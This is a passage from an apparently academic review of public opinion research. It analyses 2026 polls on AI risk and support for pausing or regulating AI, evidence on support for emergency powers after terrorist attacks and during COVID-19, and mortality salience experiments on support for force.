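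Other pollsters asked whether AI was developing too fast. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for The Economist almost four months earlier, 65 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. Alarming news over the summer therefore seems to have had little effect on these broad attitudes.

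The public takes warnings from AI companies seriously even though it distrusts the people who run them. Only 26 percent of Politico's respondents thought industry leaders' warnings of existential risk were a marketing stunt, but 74 percent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in those leaders. Securitisation theorists expect a speaker's standing to affect whether an audience accepts a warning. These results suggest that audiences sometimes believe speakers they distrust, perhaps because a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest.

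Trust in leaders matters more when they ask for power. Labow found that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31 percent approved of how President Trump was dealing with it. A public with this little trust could believe that the danger is real and still refuse to give emergency powers to the government in office.

### Stopping AI, slowing it or setting standards

Politico, Quinnipiac and the AI Policy Institute, a research group that publishes polls to inform policymakers, asked Americans about halting AI development. The share who chose a halt ranged from 21 to 63 percent, depending on the other options offered.

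| Poll, 2026 | Choices offered | Share choosing to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), June | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September, as reported by Landymore | A pause in development, or continuing for the sake of AI's benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, slowing down, or one of two other options | 30% |
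| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The first and last rows come from the same survey of 1,007 likely voters, so neither the date nor the sample explains the 42-point gap. People who wanted some control over AI had to choose a ban in the first row, but in the last row they could choose standards, and 66 percent did. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63 percent as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a demand for prohibition, which is the natural reading. When respondents had to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78 percent chose standards and 8 percent chose no regulation.

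A similar change occurred in the institute's questions about local data centres. An identically described ban had 57 percent support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent when the alternative was one with safeguards. Some of the 70 percent of Americans who told Gallup they opposed a local AI data centre might therefore accept a regulated one.

The standards option had an advantage in these contests because respondents could easily infer that it would work. It required companies to put in guardrails to prevent AI from being used to make biological weapons or from evading human control. The question left out the possibility that no standard can control a superintelligent system, which would be a good reason to prefer a ban. The result shows that people prefer a milder remedy when it sounds adequate, as the extended parallel process model predicts.

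Another pair of answers from the survey shows how much measured support depends on the format of the question. In an agree-or-disagree item, 82 percent agreed that developers should have to prove they can control a smarter-than-human AI before they build one. Yet only 21 percent chose the temporary ban over standards, although the ban would also have lasted only until research proved more powerful systems safe. The two policies differ, because the ban would also cover AI that is more powerful than today's but less capable than a human. A voter could also regard proof of control as one of the mandatory standards. Still, a campaigner could truthfully cite the survey as evidence either that four in five voters want to halt the race to superintelligence or that four in five do not choose a ban.

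Majorities oppose superintelligence in polls that ask about it directly. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and published the results shortly before the midterm elections. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports 68 percent support for the pause and ban that Sanders and Casar propose. The article appeared almost two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so respondents must have judged a description of it and could not have weighed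 details such as its prison terms.

People can favour caution on AI even when a survey question mentions a foreign rival. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But respondents could choose a "careful approach" without supporting any particular law, and the question shows little about what people would accept if they thought China was weeks from a decisive lead.

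The language of security did not help either. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before a model's release, but only 59 percent supported national-security testing of the most capable models by the federal government. Support was 16 points lower among Democrats and 7 points lower among Republicans. Securitisation theory would imply the opposite. The comparison is imperfect because the questions also differed in who would do the testing and which models they would test, and because national security is a wider category than survival. Still, it suggests that security language can put off some of the people a speaker needs to persuade.

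The institute and Bryson Gillette both work to influence public debate, and sponsors can influence results through the questions they choose. The institute also recruited its respondents from online panels that people volunteer to join, whereas the AP-NORC centre used a randomly sampled panel. The institute's stated margin of error of 4.2 points therefore understates the uncertainty in its results, because it does not cover the ways volunteers differ from other voters. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) used a different method and reached much the same conclusion about the public's preferences. It found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

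### Whether worried people want stronger measures

When a poll finds both high concern and high support for regulation, the worried people are not necessarily the ones who want regulation. The totals do set limits on how closely the two groups can match.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and 73 percent were concerned about human survival. Even if everyone who was concerned or had no opinion supported standards, at least two in five of the unconcerned must have supported them too. They may have been thinking of fraud, jobs or children's use of chatbots. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI, so at least 43 percent of all adults were concerned about human survival but did not choose to stop. Concern about extinction is thus neither necessary for supporting a mild measure nor sufficient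 for supporting a drastic one.

Comparisons between groups suggest that concern still has some effect on support for drastic action, or is at least correlated with it. Among the AI Policy Institute's respondents aged 18 to 34, 41 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 56 percent of all voters. Fifty percent of the younger group preferred required government review of powerful models to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters.

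But the age pattern may not be reliable. The AP-NORC poll found the reverse, with people under 30 more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60. The surveys used different questions and recruitment methods. Even a stable difference between age groups would not prove that worried individuals favour regulation, because young and older people could differ in both worry and support for regulation for unrelated reasons, such as how much they use AI at work.

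Party loyalty also affects how people respond to the same perceived danger. In Politico's poll, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, and fairly close on whether the risk was at least moderate (60 and 70 percent, respectively). Yet 44 percent of Trump voters wanted a pause, compared with 58 percent of Harris voters. Another 40 percent of Trump voters wanted to continue because of AI's potential benefits, compared with 28 percent of Harris voters. Some of the gap probably reflects what each side thinks AI is good for and how much it trusts government to intervene, as Jäger's work on civil liberties would suggest. Researchers need randomised tests of AI messages to separate the effect of perceived danger from these influences.

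All these AI measures are also fairly mild compared with detention without charge or an air strike, so the polls provide little evidence about support for such steps. Even for the "off switch" that 86 percent favoured, the AI Policy Institute's survey did not specify who could use it or whether a court could overrule them.

### What people would give up

People give up nothing by answering a poll, so pollsters sometimes mention a measure's drawback in the question. A Quinnipiac University poll asked whether people supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But 77 percent of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most of them saw the slowdown as a benefit.

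A better test makes people choose between preventing extinction and other things they value, as Coleman and colleagues did in several studies. In the first, 62.7 percent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be for reducing the risk to deserve that priority. The median answer was 30 percent, six times the median estimate of the actual risk. For 71.4 percent of respondents, the required likelihood was higher than their own estimate of the risk.

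At most 28.6 percent of the sample gave figures that would make preventing extinction the top priority, although 62.7 percent had agreed that it should be. At least a third of respondents therefore agreed with the statement even though their own figures did not support it. Some may have been unsure how to express a belief as a percentage. Others probably agreed because it is easy to endorse human survival when the statement names no competing priority.

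When a different group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transportation and car crashes. Rankings of extinction varied more than those of any other issue, so many people evidently put it near the top and many others near the bottom. A politician who warns of human extinction may therefore find a committed minority ready to make sacrifices, even if the typical voter cares more about healthcare.

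The question format also mattered here. In a later study, 1,000 people divided limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring the prevention of extinction). The comparison group averaged +0.54, slightly in favour of preventing extinction. When there was no competing use for the money, as in the first study, the median respondent thought the world should spend 11 percent of its income on reducing extinction risks. By that standard, spending a tenth of national income, which Billet and colleagues offered as an extreme action, is not extreme, and support for it is weak evidence of willingness to accept martial law.

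In an experiment within the study of 1,000 people, half of the respondents first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority, then answered the same question about extinction. This comparison made the much larger stakes of extinction obvious, and the median likelihood people required for extinction fell from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But their allocation of resources barely changed (*d* = 0.07). In a further experiment with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning did not raise the priority they gave to extinction either.

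These experiments are evidence against the idea that ordinary people set priorities by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Neither experiment was meant to make extinction seem more likely or more frightening, so they do not test the effects of fear. In the first sample, 92.4 percent believed humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. Respondents in the second study rated governments as the most able to reduce it, at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and individual citizens as the least able, at 3.04.

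## Evidence from terrorist attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic

People polled about AI are judging a danger that few of them have experienced. Terrorist attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic let researchers survey people during a crisis. Some studies compare people who answered a survey just before an attack with people who answered just after it. Since respondents could not foresee the attack, this comparison comes close to random assignment.

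### Perceived threat and anxiety after September 11

The best-known evidence that perceived threat and anxiety have different political effects comes from *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, for which Huddy, Feldman and colleagues interviewed 1,549 US adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002. They measured perceived threat by asking how concerned people were about another attack on the country, about a biological or chemical attack, and about an attack that would harm them, a friend or a relative. They measured anxiety by asking how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened when thinking about the September 11 attacks and the American response.

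Eighty-six percent of respondents were concerned about another attack, but only 31 percent had felt scared at least sometimes. The correlation between the two reactions was 0.57, so people who perceived more threat tended to feel more anxious, but many who perceived a threat stayed calm.

The researchers then estimated how support for various policies changed with each reaction, controlling for the other reaction and for traits such as party, ideology and education. The table compares people near the top of each scale with people near the bottom, using a politically moderate white man as the reference case.

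| Policy or opinion | Overall support | Effect of high perceived threat | Effect of high anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| More military action, even with significant American casualties | 72% | +21 points | −14 points |
| A leading American role in solving world problems | 63% | +24 | −14 |
| Approval of President Bush | 90% | +10 | −8 |
| A compulsory national identity card | 56% | +24 | +9 (not significant) |
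| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | 29% | +23 | +1 (not significant) |
| Monitoring of ordinary Americans' calls and emails | 31% | +16 | +7 (not significant) |

Perceived threat raised support for every measure, at home and abroad. Anxiety lowered support for military force, as expected. Huddy and colleagues had also suggested that anxiety might increase support for surveillance, but they found no clear evidence that it did. The estimates for identity cards and phone monitoring are positive, however, and are consistent with a modest effect. Anxious people knew less about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden, though they watched slightly more television news.

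The survey's anxiety questions mentioned the American response as well as the attacks, so some people may have felt anxious because they already opposed the war. The researchers checked this by questioning the same people again in October 2002, using anxiety questions that mentioned only anti-American terrorists. Anxious respondents were still more likely to oppose war, now with Iraq, so the original wording probably doesn't explain the result.

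Some deeper outlook may produce both a sense of threat and support for tough policies. People who valued obedience over creativity in children, a common measure of authoritarianism, perceived more threat and were more supportive of surveillance. The researchers accounted for that trait but could not account for every trait like it. Perceived threat was also not the only source of support. Even the minority who saw very little risk of future terrorism favoured military action, perhaps as punishment for the attack that had already happened.

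### The average effect across hundreds of studies

Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* is a meta-analysis that examines how far such results hold elsewhere. It converts the results of 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries, to a common scale and averages them. Some of the studies compared people before and after an attack, some showed respondents news of one, and others asked how threatened, afraid or angry people felt.

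Terrorism had an average correlation of 0.126 with hostility to outsiders, such as Muslims or immigrants, and 0.131 with political conservatism, a category that includes authoritarian attitudes and support for military retaliation. These effects are small, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.25 when comparing two groups of equal size. Godefroidt estimates that an effect of this size would move someone who felt neutral about the Republican Party from 50 to 57 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The correlation was somewhat higher, 0.164, for support for stricter security policies at the expense of civil liberties, the outcome closest to extraordinary measures.

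The results depended heavily on research design. For hostility to outsiders, the average was 0.167 in correlational studies based on a single survey, 0.090 in experiments, and 0.089 in studies that followed people over time or compared them before and after an attack. For conservatism, the average was 0.158 in studies of people's threat perceptions but 0.072 in studies of exposure to a specific attack, either real or in a news story.

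Shared causes, reverse causation and respondents' tendency to agree with survey questions could all inflate correlations within a single survey. Consistent with this, the correlation between terrorism and hostility to outsiders was 0.143 when researchers measured both on the same day and 0.062 when they measured them at least a day apart.

However, studies of exposure can also make perceived threat seem less important than it is. Suppose support for surveillance rises by 0.16 standard deviations for every standard deviation of perceived threat, but news of an attack raises perceived threat by only half a standard deviation because many people were already worried and others hardly reacted. Exposure to the news will then raise support by only 0.08 standard deviations. The 0.08 figure is a better guide to the effect of one more attack or warning, while 0.16 may be closer to the difference in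 support between a calm person and an alarmed one.

### Rally effects

Terrorism can also make citizens trust their leaders more and feel more attached to their country, which political scientists call a rally effect. This could help a leader who wants emergency powers. But the average correlation between terrorism and these attitudes was only 0.090, and it came mostly from studies of September 11, which averaged 0.224. All other studies together averaged 0.061. In Israel, which has long experience of terrorism, the average was 0.004, practically zero.

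Rallies were also larger around Republican politicians, incumbents and especially George W. Bush. This part of the literature showed signs of publication bias, so the true average may be even lower. Conflict may help some leaders more than others, since people tend to prefer dominant leaders when they feel at war. The evidence gives little reason to expect that every president who announces a grave danger will gain the public's trust.

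Most of the research also concerns Islamist terrorism, and only 2 percent of the estimates deal with far-right terrorism. Attacks by people other than Islamists had weaker effects on conservatism (0.076, compared with 0.130 for Islamist attacks). Hostility to a foreign or unfamiliar group may therefore account for part of the apparent response to danger.

### How long the effects last

Researchers who examined 837 estimates of the effects of Islamist terrorism in Western democracies found that the effects shrank by about 0.01 standard deviations a year from 2001 to 2019. But much of the early work was American and concerned September 11, which had unusually large effects. When the researchers accounted for the country, the number of deaths and the study design, the decline almost disappeared. It therefore gives little support to some commentators' view that Western publics have become used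 to terrorism.

In the days after the London Bridge attack of June 2017, users of an online voting guide were 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations more supportive of tough security policies than people who had used it just before. After a smaller attack in the same area in November 2019, the difference was 0.12 to 0.13. Given that the questions had changed slightly and the 2017 attack killed more people, these results are close enough to suggest that the British public had not become less responsive to such attacks. In both years, the increase in support was still visible on election day, up to two weeks after the attack.

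Larger attacks seem to produce longer-lasting reactions. After the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, Britons' perceptions of the risk stayed high for at least four months, and the public remained more willing to trade civil liberties for security. After the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, perceptions of risk rose just as sharply but fell close to their earlier level within four months.

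Personal worry can last much longer. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, 58 percent of Americans worried just after September 11 that they or a relative might become a victim of terrorism. This share fell to about 40 percent by the end of 2001 and stayed there for some fifteen years. *Putting Terror in Its Place* (Silverman, Kent and Gelpi, 2022) gives an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack as about 1 in 3.5 million a year. At that rate, a family of ten people who each live for 80 years has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of losing a member to terrorism. People who think such a loss is likely greatly overestimate the danger, so they may support excessive measures.

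### What happens when perceived threat falls

After September 11, Democrats and Republicans agreed on how to respond. The Senate passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, by 98 votes to 1. Six and a half years later, the share of Americans who thought another attack was likely had fallen from nearly 90 percent to well below half. Democrats' approval of how Bush was handling terrorism had fallen sharply, while Republicans' had dropped only a little. The fall in perceived threat might explain this partisan gap, but so might the Iraq war or ordinary party politics.

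Malhotra and Popp (2012), in *Bridging Partisan Divisions over Antiterrorism Policies*, tested the first explanation with a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. They gave respondents information that changed the perceived likelihood of a future attack, then asked about antiterrorism policies. Lowering perceived threat substantially reduced support for the policies, with the effect concentrated among Democrats who believed that another attack was likely. The research consortium START's summary of the project, *Bridging Partisan Division over Anti-Terrorism Policies*, lists this pattern among its hypotheses, so it does not look like a chance finding in one of many subgroups.

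Unlike Huddy's survey, this experiment provides evidence that a change in perceived threat *causes* a change in policy support. It also counts against a strong version of probability neglect, because some worried people adjusted their support when they learned that the danger was less likely than they had thought. Republicans' steadier support could be a sign of probability neglect, but they may have favoured the policies for other reasons, such as loyalty to Bush. The result suggests that support for extraordinary measures can be reversed, at least among people who would not ordinarily favour them.

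### Willingness to give up rights during the pandemic

COVID-19 had no human enemy to punish, so it offers a better test of whether danger alone makes people accept restrictions. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues collected about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries for *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023). Most came from a weekly survey in 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. The rest came from a longer questionnaire that 13,352 people in seven countries, including China, completed in March and April 2020.

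Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in such a crisis to protect the health of society. They also rated statements about giving the government access to personal data, letting it control the media, and suspending democratic procedures to give the president or prime minister more power. The researchers counted anyone who answered above 5 as willing. By this measure, 77 percent of people were willing to sacrifice rights at the start of the pandemic, ranging from 42 percent in Japan to 83 percent in China. These percentages may be too high, because each statement mentioned a benefit of the sacrifice but no drawback.

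Alsan and colleagues mainly asked whether health insecurity, meaning concern about one's own or other people's health and about the strain on hospitals, made people more willing to accept extraordinary measures. A simple correlation would have the same problems as the surveys on terrorism, so they used differences in when and where the virus killed people. They compared weeks of high and low mortality in the same region, after removing changes common to all regions in a given week. They then estimated how much the additional deaths raised health insecurity and how much willingness rose with it. They also accounted for lockdowns, since a deadly week might bring new rules that changed people's opinions directly.

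A one-standard-deviation increase in health insecurity raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 10.5 percentage points, to relax privacy protections by 12.9 points, and to accept government control of the media by 17.4 points.

The researchers also ran an experiment in every country covered by the longer questionnaire except China, where the outbreak was already under control. Half the respondents, chosen at random, saw an explanation of how quickly infections multiply, photographs of overwhelmed hospitals, and graphics showing how social distancing could keep the number of patients within hospitals' capacity. The information raised health insecurity, which increased willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by an estimated 16 points. Support for relaxing democratic rights and procedures rose by 13.8 points.

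These figures may be larger than the direct effect of reading the information, because the method divides the change in support by the change in health insecurity. For example, if the information had raised insecurity by a quarter of a standard deviation and support by 4 points, the estimate would be 16 points per standard deviation.

Across both approaches, Alsan and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in health insecurity raises willingness to sacrifice civil liberties by 68 to 83 percent of the gap between the average Chinese and American citizen. That gap is smaller than the contrast between an authoritarian state and a democracy might suggest. The estimated effects are 10.5 and 16 points, so the gap must be less than 25 points. It is also based on survey answers. The researchers left some questions about democracy out of the Chinese questionnaire because they were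 politically sensitive, and Chinese respondents may have been guarded in answering the rest.

The experiment relies on the assumption that the information changed people's willingness only by making them feel less secure. That is doubtful, because the graphics also showed that restrictions would work, which should itself raise support according to the extended parallel process model. But a rise in regional deaths had a similar effect without showing that distancing works, so health insecurity probably had an effect of its own.

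### Whether people weighed lives against liberties

Some of the questions came close to testing for overreaction. The researchers asked respondents how many lives a policy would have to save, out of every 100 people who would otherwise die of COVID-19, for them to support it. Without the health information, respondents said on average that tracking the phones of people who had tested positive would have to save 49 lives, and tracking everyone's phones 55. Greater health insecurity lowered these thresholds by about 11 and 14 lives.

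Frightened people were willing to accept surveillance that would save fewer lives out of every 100, but they may not have lowered their standards, because the question did not specify how many people would die in total. Someone who thinks tracking is justified if it saves at least 50,000 lives will require it to prevent 50 of every 100 deaths if she expects 100,000 deaths. If she learns that the virus could kill 130,000, the same standard requires only 38. When the researchers later compared this question with a version that fixed the total number of deaths, the correlation between people's answers was 0.76. This suggests the question measured something stable, but does not show whether the experiment changed people's standards or only how many deaths they expected.

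Stated willingness was also somewhat related to behaviour. Greater health insecurity made people 22.2 percentage points more likely to want a contact-tracing app, a relative increase of almost half. The researchers measured this by offering a link to the app, so the result shows interest rather than sustained use.

In a separate survey, researchers told respondents that one randomly chosen participant would decide whether $1,000 of research money went to groups such as Privacy International and Reporters Without Borders. Respondents could also have the researchers advertise real petitions against curfews, lockdowns and compulsory vaccination. Their choices correlated strongly with their answers about civil liberties. Respondents therefore seem to have answered sincerely, although neither choice required them to live under a restriction they had endorsed.

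### Why disadvantaged groups gave up rights less readily

In every country, people with less income or education were less willing to sacrifice rights than those with more. In the United States, Black people were also less willing than white people. If willingness depended on danger alone, Black Americans would probably have been more willing, because COVID-19 hit them especially hard.

In Alsan and colleagues' model, a person gives up a right when her perceived health risk exceeds a threshold, which can differ between people and between rights. A group that faces more danger but gives up less must have a higher threshold. The researchers suggest that Black Americans set a high value on rights because they struggled for so long to win them and have few other sources of political power. A wealthy person who loses the right to protest can still lobby officials or donate to a campaign.

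A similar argument could apply to poor people in other countries. They may also expect the government to enforce restrictions more harshly against them, so the same curfew would be harder on them. The survey did not separate these explanations. Either way, a national majority for emergency measures can include many people who expect the measures to affect them little.

### Whether a crisis increases support for rule by decree

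In *Executive Power in Crisis*, Lowande and Rogowski (2021) tested whether public support for pandemic measures depended on whether the president imposed them alone. Their preregistered survey experiment, conducted on 30 March 2020 with more than 8,000 American adults, covered 11 possible measures, including price controls, limits on travel between states and the detention of infected people. Some respondents read that President Trump and Republicans in Congress had passed a law to introduce each measure. Others read that Trump had signed an executive order, which does not need a vote in Congress.

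Whether Trump acted alone made almost no difference to how much people liked the measures. Acting alone should have raised support if the crisis had created an appetite for strong leadership, and lowered it if people still cared about normal procedure. The difference did not vary with the number of local cases or deaths, or with people's concern about their own health. Party and ideology strongly predicted support for the measures, even in places where the outbreak was severe. Lowande and Rogowski suggest that this polarisation may limit a president's ability to exploit a crisis, because opponents will resist whatever he proposes.

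In ordinary times, presidents tend to lose some support when they bypass Congress, so the lack of any penalty in this experiment may mean that the crisis had removed a normal restraint. The experiment cannot confirm this because it had no comparison group from before the pandemic. About a third of respondents also supported suspending Congress or delaying the 2020 presidential election, and more than half either supported these steps or had no objection. Suspending Congress by law would follow the usual procedure but still remove a basic check on the president.

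The comparison was also narrow, because both descriptions involved Trump and the one about a law mentioned only Republicans. A law with support from both parties might have been more popular than an executive order. The researchers ran the survey early in the pandemic, when the United States had about 100,000 confirmed cases. They caution against assuming that people would respond the same way to other emergencies or presidents.

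Their results are compatible with those of Alsan and colleagues because the two teams asked different questions. A frightened person may want the government to restrict travel and not care whether the order comes from Congress or the president. She would count as more willing to give up her freedom of movement but show no preference for a presidential decree.

Health insecurity also raised support for relaxing democratic procedures, which is harder to reconcile with the other experiment. The wording may explain the difference. Alsan and colleagues told respondents that the purpose of suspending procedures was "to ensure swift government actions", so those who agreed may have wanted the speed. In the other experiment, the government had already adopted the measure in both versions, so an executive order offered no advantage in speed. On this reading, fear makes people want protection, and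 they accept rule by decree when they think it will protect them sooner. Researchers could test this by telling respondents that a legislature would act as quickly as a president. If health insecurity still raised support for suspending democratic procedures, the desire for speed could not be the whole explanation.

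## Experiments that remind people of death

During a pandemic or after a terrorist attack, people think about their own death, but they also learn about a danger and may have an enemy to blame. Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of thinking about death by asking people to write about dying, a procedure known as mortality salience. In hundreds of experiments, this seemed to make people more attached to their country or more hostile to its critics. Larger and stricter studies have mostly failed to find such effects.

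### The theory and the standard experiment

These experiments test terror management theory, which draws on the writings of Ernest Becker. *Deliver Us From Evil* (Landau, Solomon and colleagues, 2004) sets out the theory's reasoning. People know that they will die, possibly at any moment, and this knowledge could cause crippling anxiety. They protect themselves by putting faith in a worldview, such as a religion or a national ideal, that promises them an afterlife or a part in something that will outlast them. Anyone who rejects the worldview weakens that protection, so believers respond to that person with hostility.

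The theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will defend their worldview more fiercely. In an early test, reported in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990), participants who had thought about death rated essays praising the United States especially highly and essays criticising it especially poorly. In another experiment, participants who had thought about death gave larger helpings of painfully spicy sauce to a person who had attacked their political views.

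The usual experiment starts with a few personality questionnaires that disguise its purpose. Half the participants, chosen at random, then describe how they feel when they think about their own death and what they think will happen to them as they die and afterwards. The others answer similar questions about something else, such as television or dental pain. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task, such as a word puzzle, and finally answers the questions that interest the researchers.

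The experiments include the delay because the theory distinguishes two defences. While people are consciously thinking about death, they push the problem away, for instance by resolving to exercise more. They defend their worldview only once they have stopped consciously thinking about death but the thought can still easily return.

Landau and colleagues found that writing about death did not change people's mood, and the task gives them no information about any danger. It therefore seems to change neither anxiety nor perceived threat, the two reactions that Huddy and colleagues measured after September 11.

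### Support for President Bush and for extreme force

In October 2003, Landau and colleagues had 97 students at Rutgers University write about death or television and then read a paragraph praising President Bush, the invasion of Iraq and his homeland security policy. On a five-point scale of support, the death group averaged 4.16 and the television group 2.09. In another experiment, 74 students wrote about death, the September 11 attacks or an upcoming exam. Writing about death or the attacks raised support for Bush but did not make students describe themselves as more conservative.

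Students may have become more agreeable to any persuasive text, so the researchers dropped the persuasive paragraph in their last experiment. In it, they asked 157 students at Brooklyn College direct questions in May 2004, six months before the presidential election. Those who had written about death were more favourable to Bush and to voting for him, and less favourable to his opponent, John Kerry, than those who had written about intense pain.

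The first result is too large to believe. It corresponds to a *d* of about 2.2, which would put the average student in the death group above almost 99 percent of the television group. Godefroidt's meta-analysis found effects of about 0.25 for terrorism itself, and two short writing tasks are unlikely to have almost nine times that effect. Liking a president is also not the same as accepting extraordinary measures, although the paragraph did endorse a war.

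Pyszczynski and three colleagues studied support for violence more directly in experiments described in *Thoughts of Death Increase Support for Extreme Actions* (University of Colorado at Colorado Springs, 2006). In Iran, 40 students evaluated statements, supposedly by fellow students, for and against martyrdom attacks on American targets. Students normally preferred the opponent of the attacks, but those who had thought about death preferred the supporter and were more willing to consider joining the cause. In the United States, 127 Rutgers students wrote about death, September 11 or dental pain, then answered questions about pre-emptive strikes and the use of nuclear and chemical weapons. Thoughts of death and of September 11 both raised support for extreme force, most of all among conservatives.

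These outcomes are much closer to the top of the ladder of measures, but the samples were tiny. With 40 people split evenly into two groups, an observed *d* must be at least about 0.64 to be statistically significant, so a significant result probably exaggerates the effect.

### Support for a nuclear strike

The political scientist Doreen Horschig used larger and more varied samples to test whether thoughts of death make people more willing to approve a nuclear first strike. *An Illusional Nuclear Taboo* (Horschig, 2021) describes her Israeli experiment in detail. The 1,022 adult participants completed the writing task and a word puzzle, then read a realistic news article reporting that Iran could now hit Israel with a nuclear weapon. Finally, they rated how much they would approve if Israel decided to strike.

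Fifty-four percent approved of a nuclear strike. Writing about death instead of food multiplied the odds of giving a more approving answer by about 1.7. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so it doesn't mean that people who wrote about death were 1.7 times more likely to support a strike, as Horschig describes it. If half of the comparison group approved, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean 63 percent approval in the death group, 13 points higher. This odds ratio is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.3.

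This estimate rests on only 265 people from a large sample. The others received a different reminder, read about a conventional strike or failed attention checks. Those checks came after the writing task, so excluding people who failed them could have made the two groups less alike. For example, writing about death may have distracted some people more than others, and those who still read the article carefully may have had different views on nuclear weapons from those who did not.

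Horschig also compares people's answers before and after the experiment. Average approval in the death group rose from 2.54 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, but between the two questions these people had also read that Iran could attack them with a nuclear weapon. Ratings of how moral a strike would be rose by 1.2 points in the death group and by 0.8 points in the comparison group, so most of that increase occurred without any reminder of death.

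Some of the other Israeli results do not fit the theory well. People who wrote more about their death supported a nuclear strike slightly less, and support was high among people who said they were indifferent to dying. Thinking about death did not raise support for a conventional strike either. Horschig argues that Israelis don't need to be reminded of death to support one, since 74 percent already approved.

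Horschig then repeated the experiment with 591 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Thinking about death had a similar effect, multiplying the odds of greater approval by about 1.65. But the estimate fell to 1.16 when participants read that Iran would probably retaliate, and to 1.08 when they read a description of the effects of a nuclear explosion. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from no effect. In Israel, by contrast, the effect remained when participants read a warning of retaliation, and also when they read that the strike would immediately kill about half a million people.

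Earlier Israeli experiments found effects in both directions. *Vulnerability and vigilance* (Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor, 2009), as Horschig notes, found that thinking about death *reduced* support for a strike on Iran when people considered the consequences. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence* (2015), by the same researchers, found that thoughts of death increased support for a strike because people wanted retribution, and that calculations of costs and benefits did not explain the increase. If that is right, people who have been thinking about death may support a strike even if it would do nothing to protect them. But a theory that can explain more support, less support and no change, depending on the question, is hard to prove wrong.

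In Horschig's data, people who were more concerned that an enemy would attack their country were also more supportive of a nuclear strike. She measured this concern on an eight-point scale before the writing task. A difference of about three points in Israel, or about four in the United States, was associated with as large a difference in support as writing about death. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with Huddy's finding that people who perceive more threat are more supportive of military force.

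### Attempts to repeat the basic findings

The theory can explain why thoughts of death would increase support for a nuclear strike only if those thoughts first make people defend their worldview. Twenty-one laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project tested 2,220 participants and could not reproduce a classic experiment's finding that thinking about death made Americans more favourable to a pro-American writer and less favourable to an anti-American one.

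*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) also found that writing about death had no detectable effect on patriotism in either of two preregistered experiments, one with 101 Norwegian students and the other with 784 Americans.

The Norwegian experiment also included a question about extraordinary measures. Students read two essays about how Norway should respond to a terrorist attack that had happened there four years earlier. One favoured surveillance and censoring extreme views, and the other favoured open debate and democratic rights. Since most Norwegians value those rights, the theory predicts that thinking about death will make them *more* opposed to surveillance. The researchers found no such change, though with only about 50 people in each group they could easily have missed an effect of *d* = 0.2 or 0.3. The larger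 American experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of that size on patriotism.

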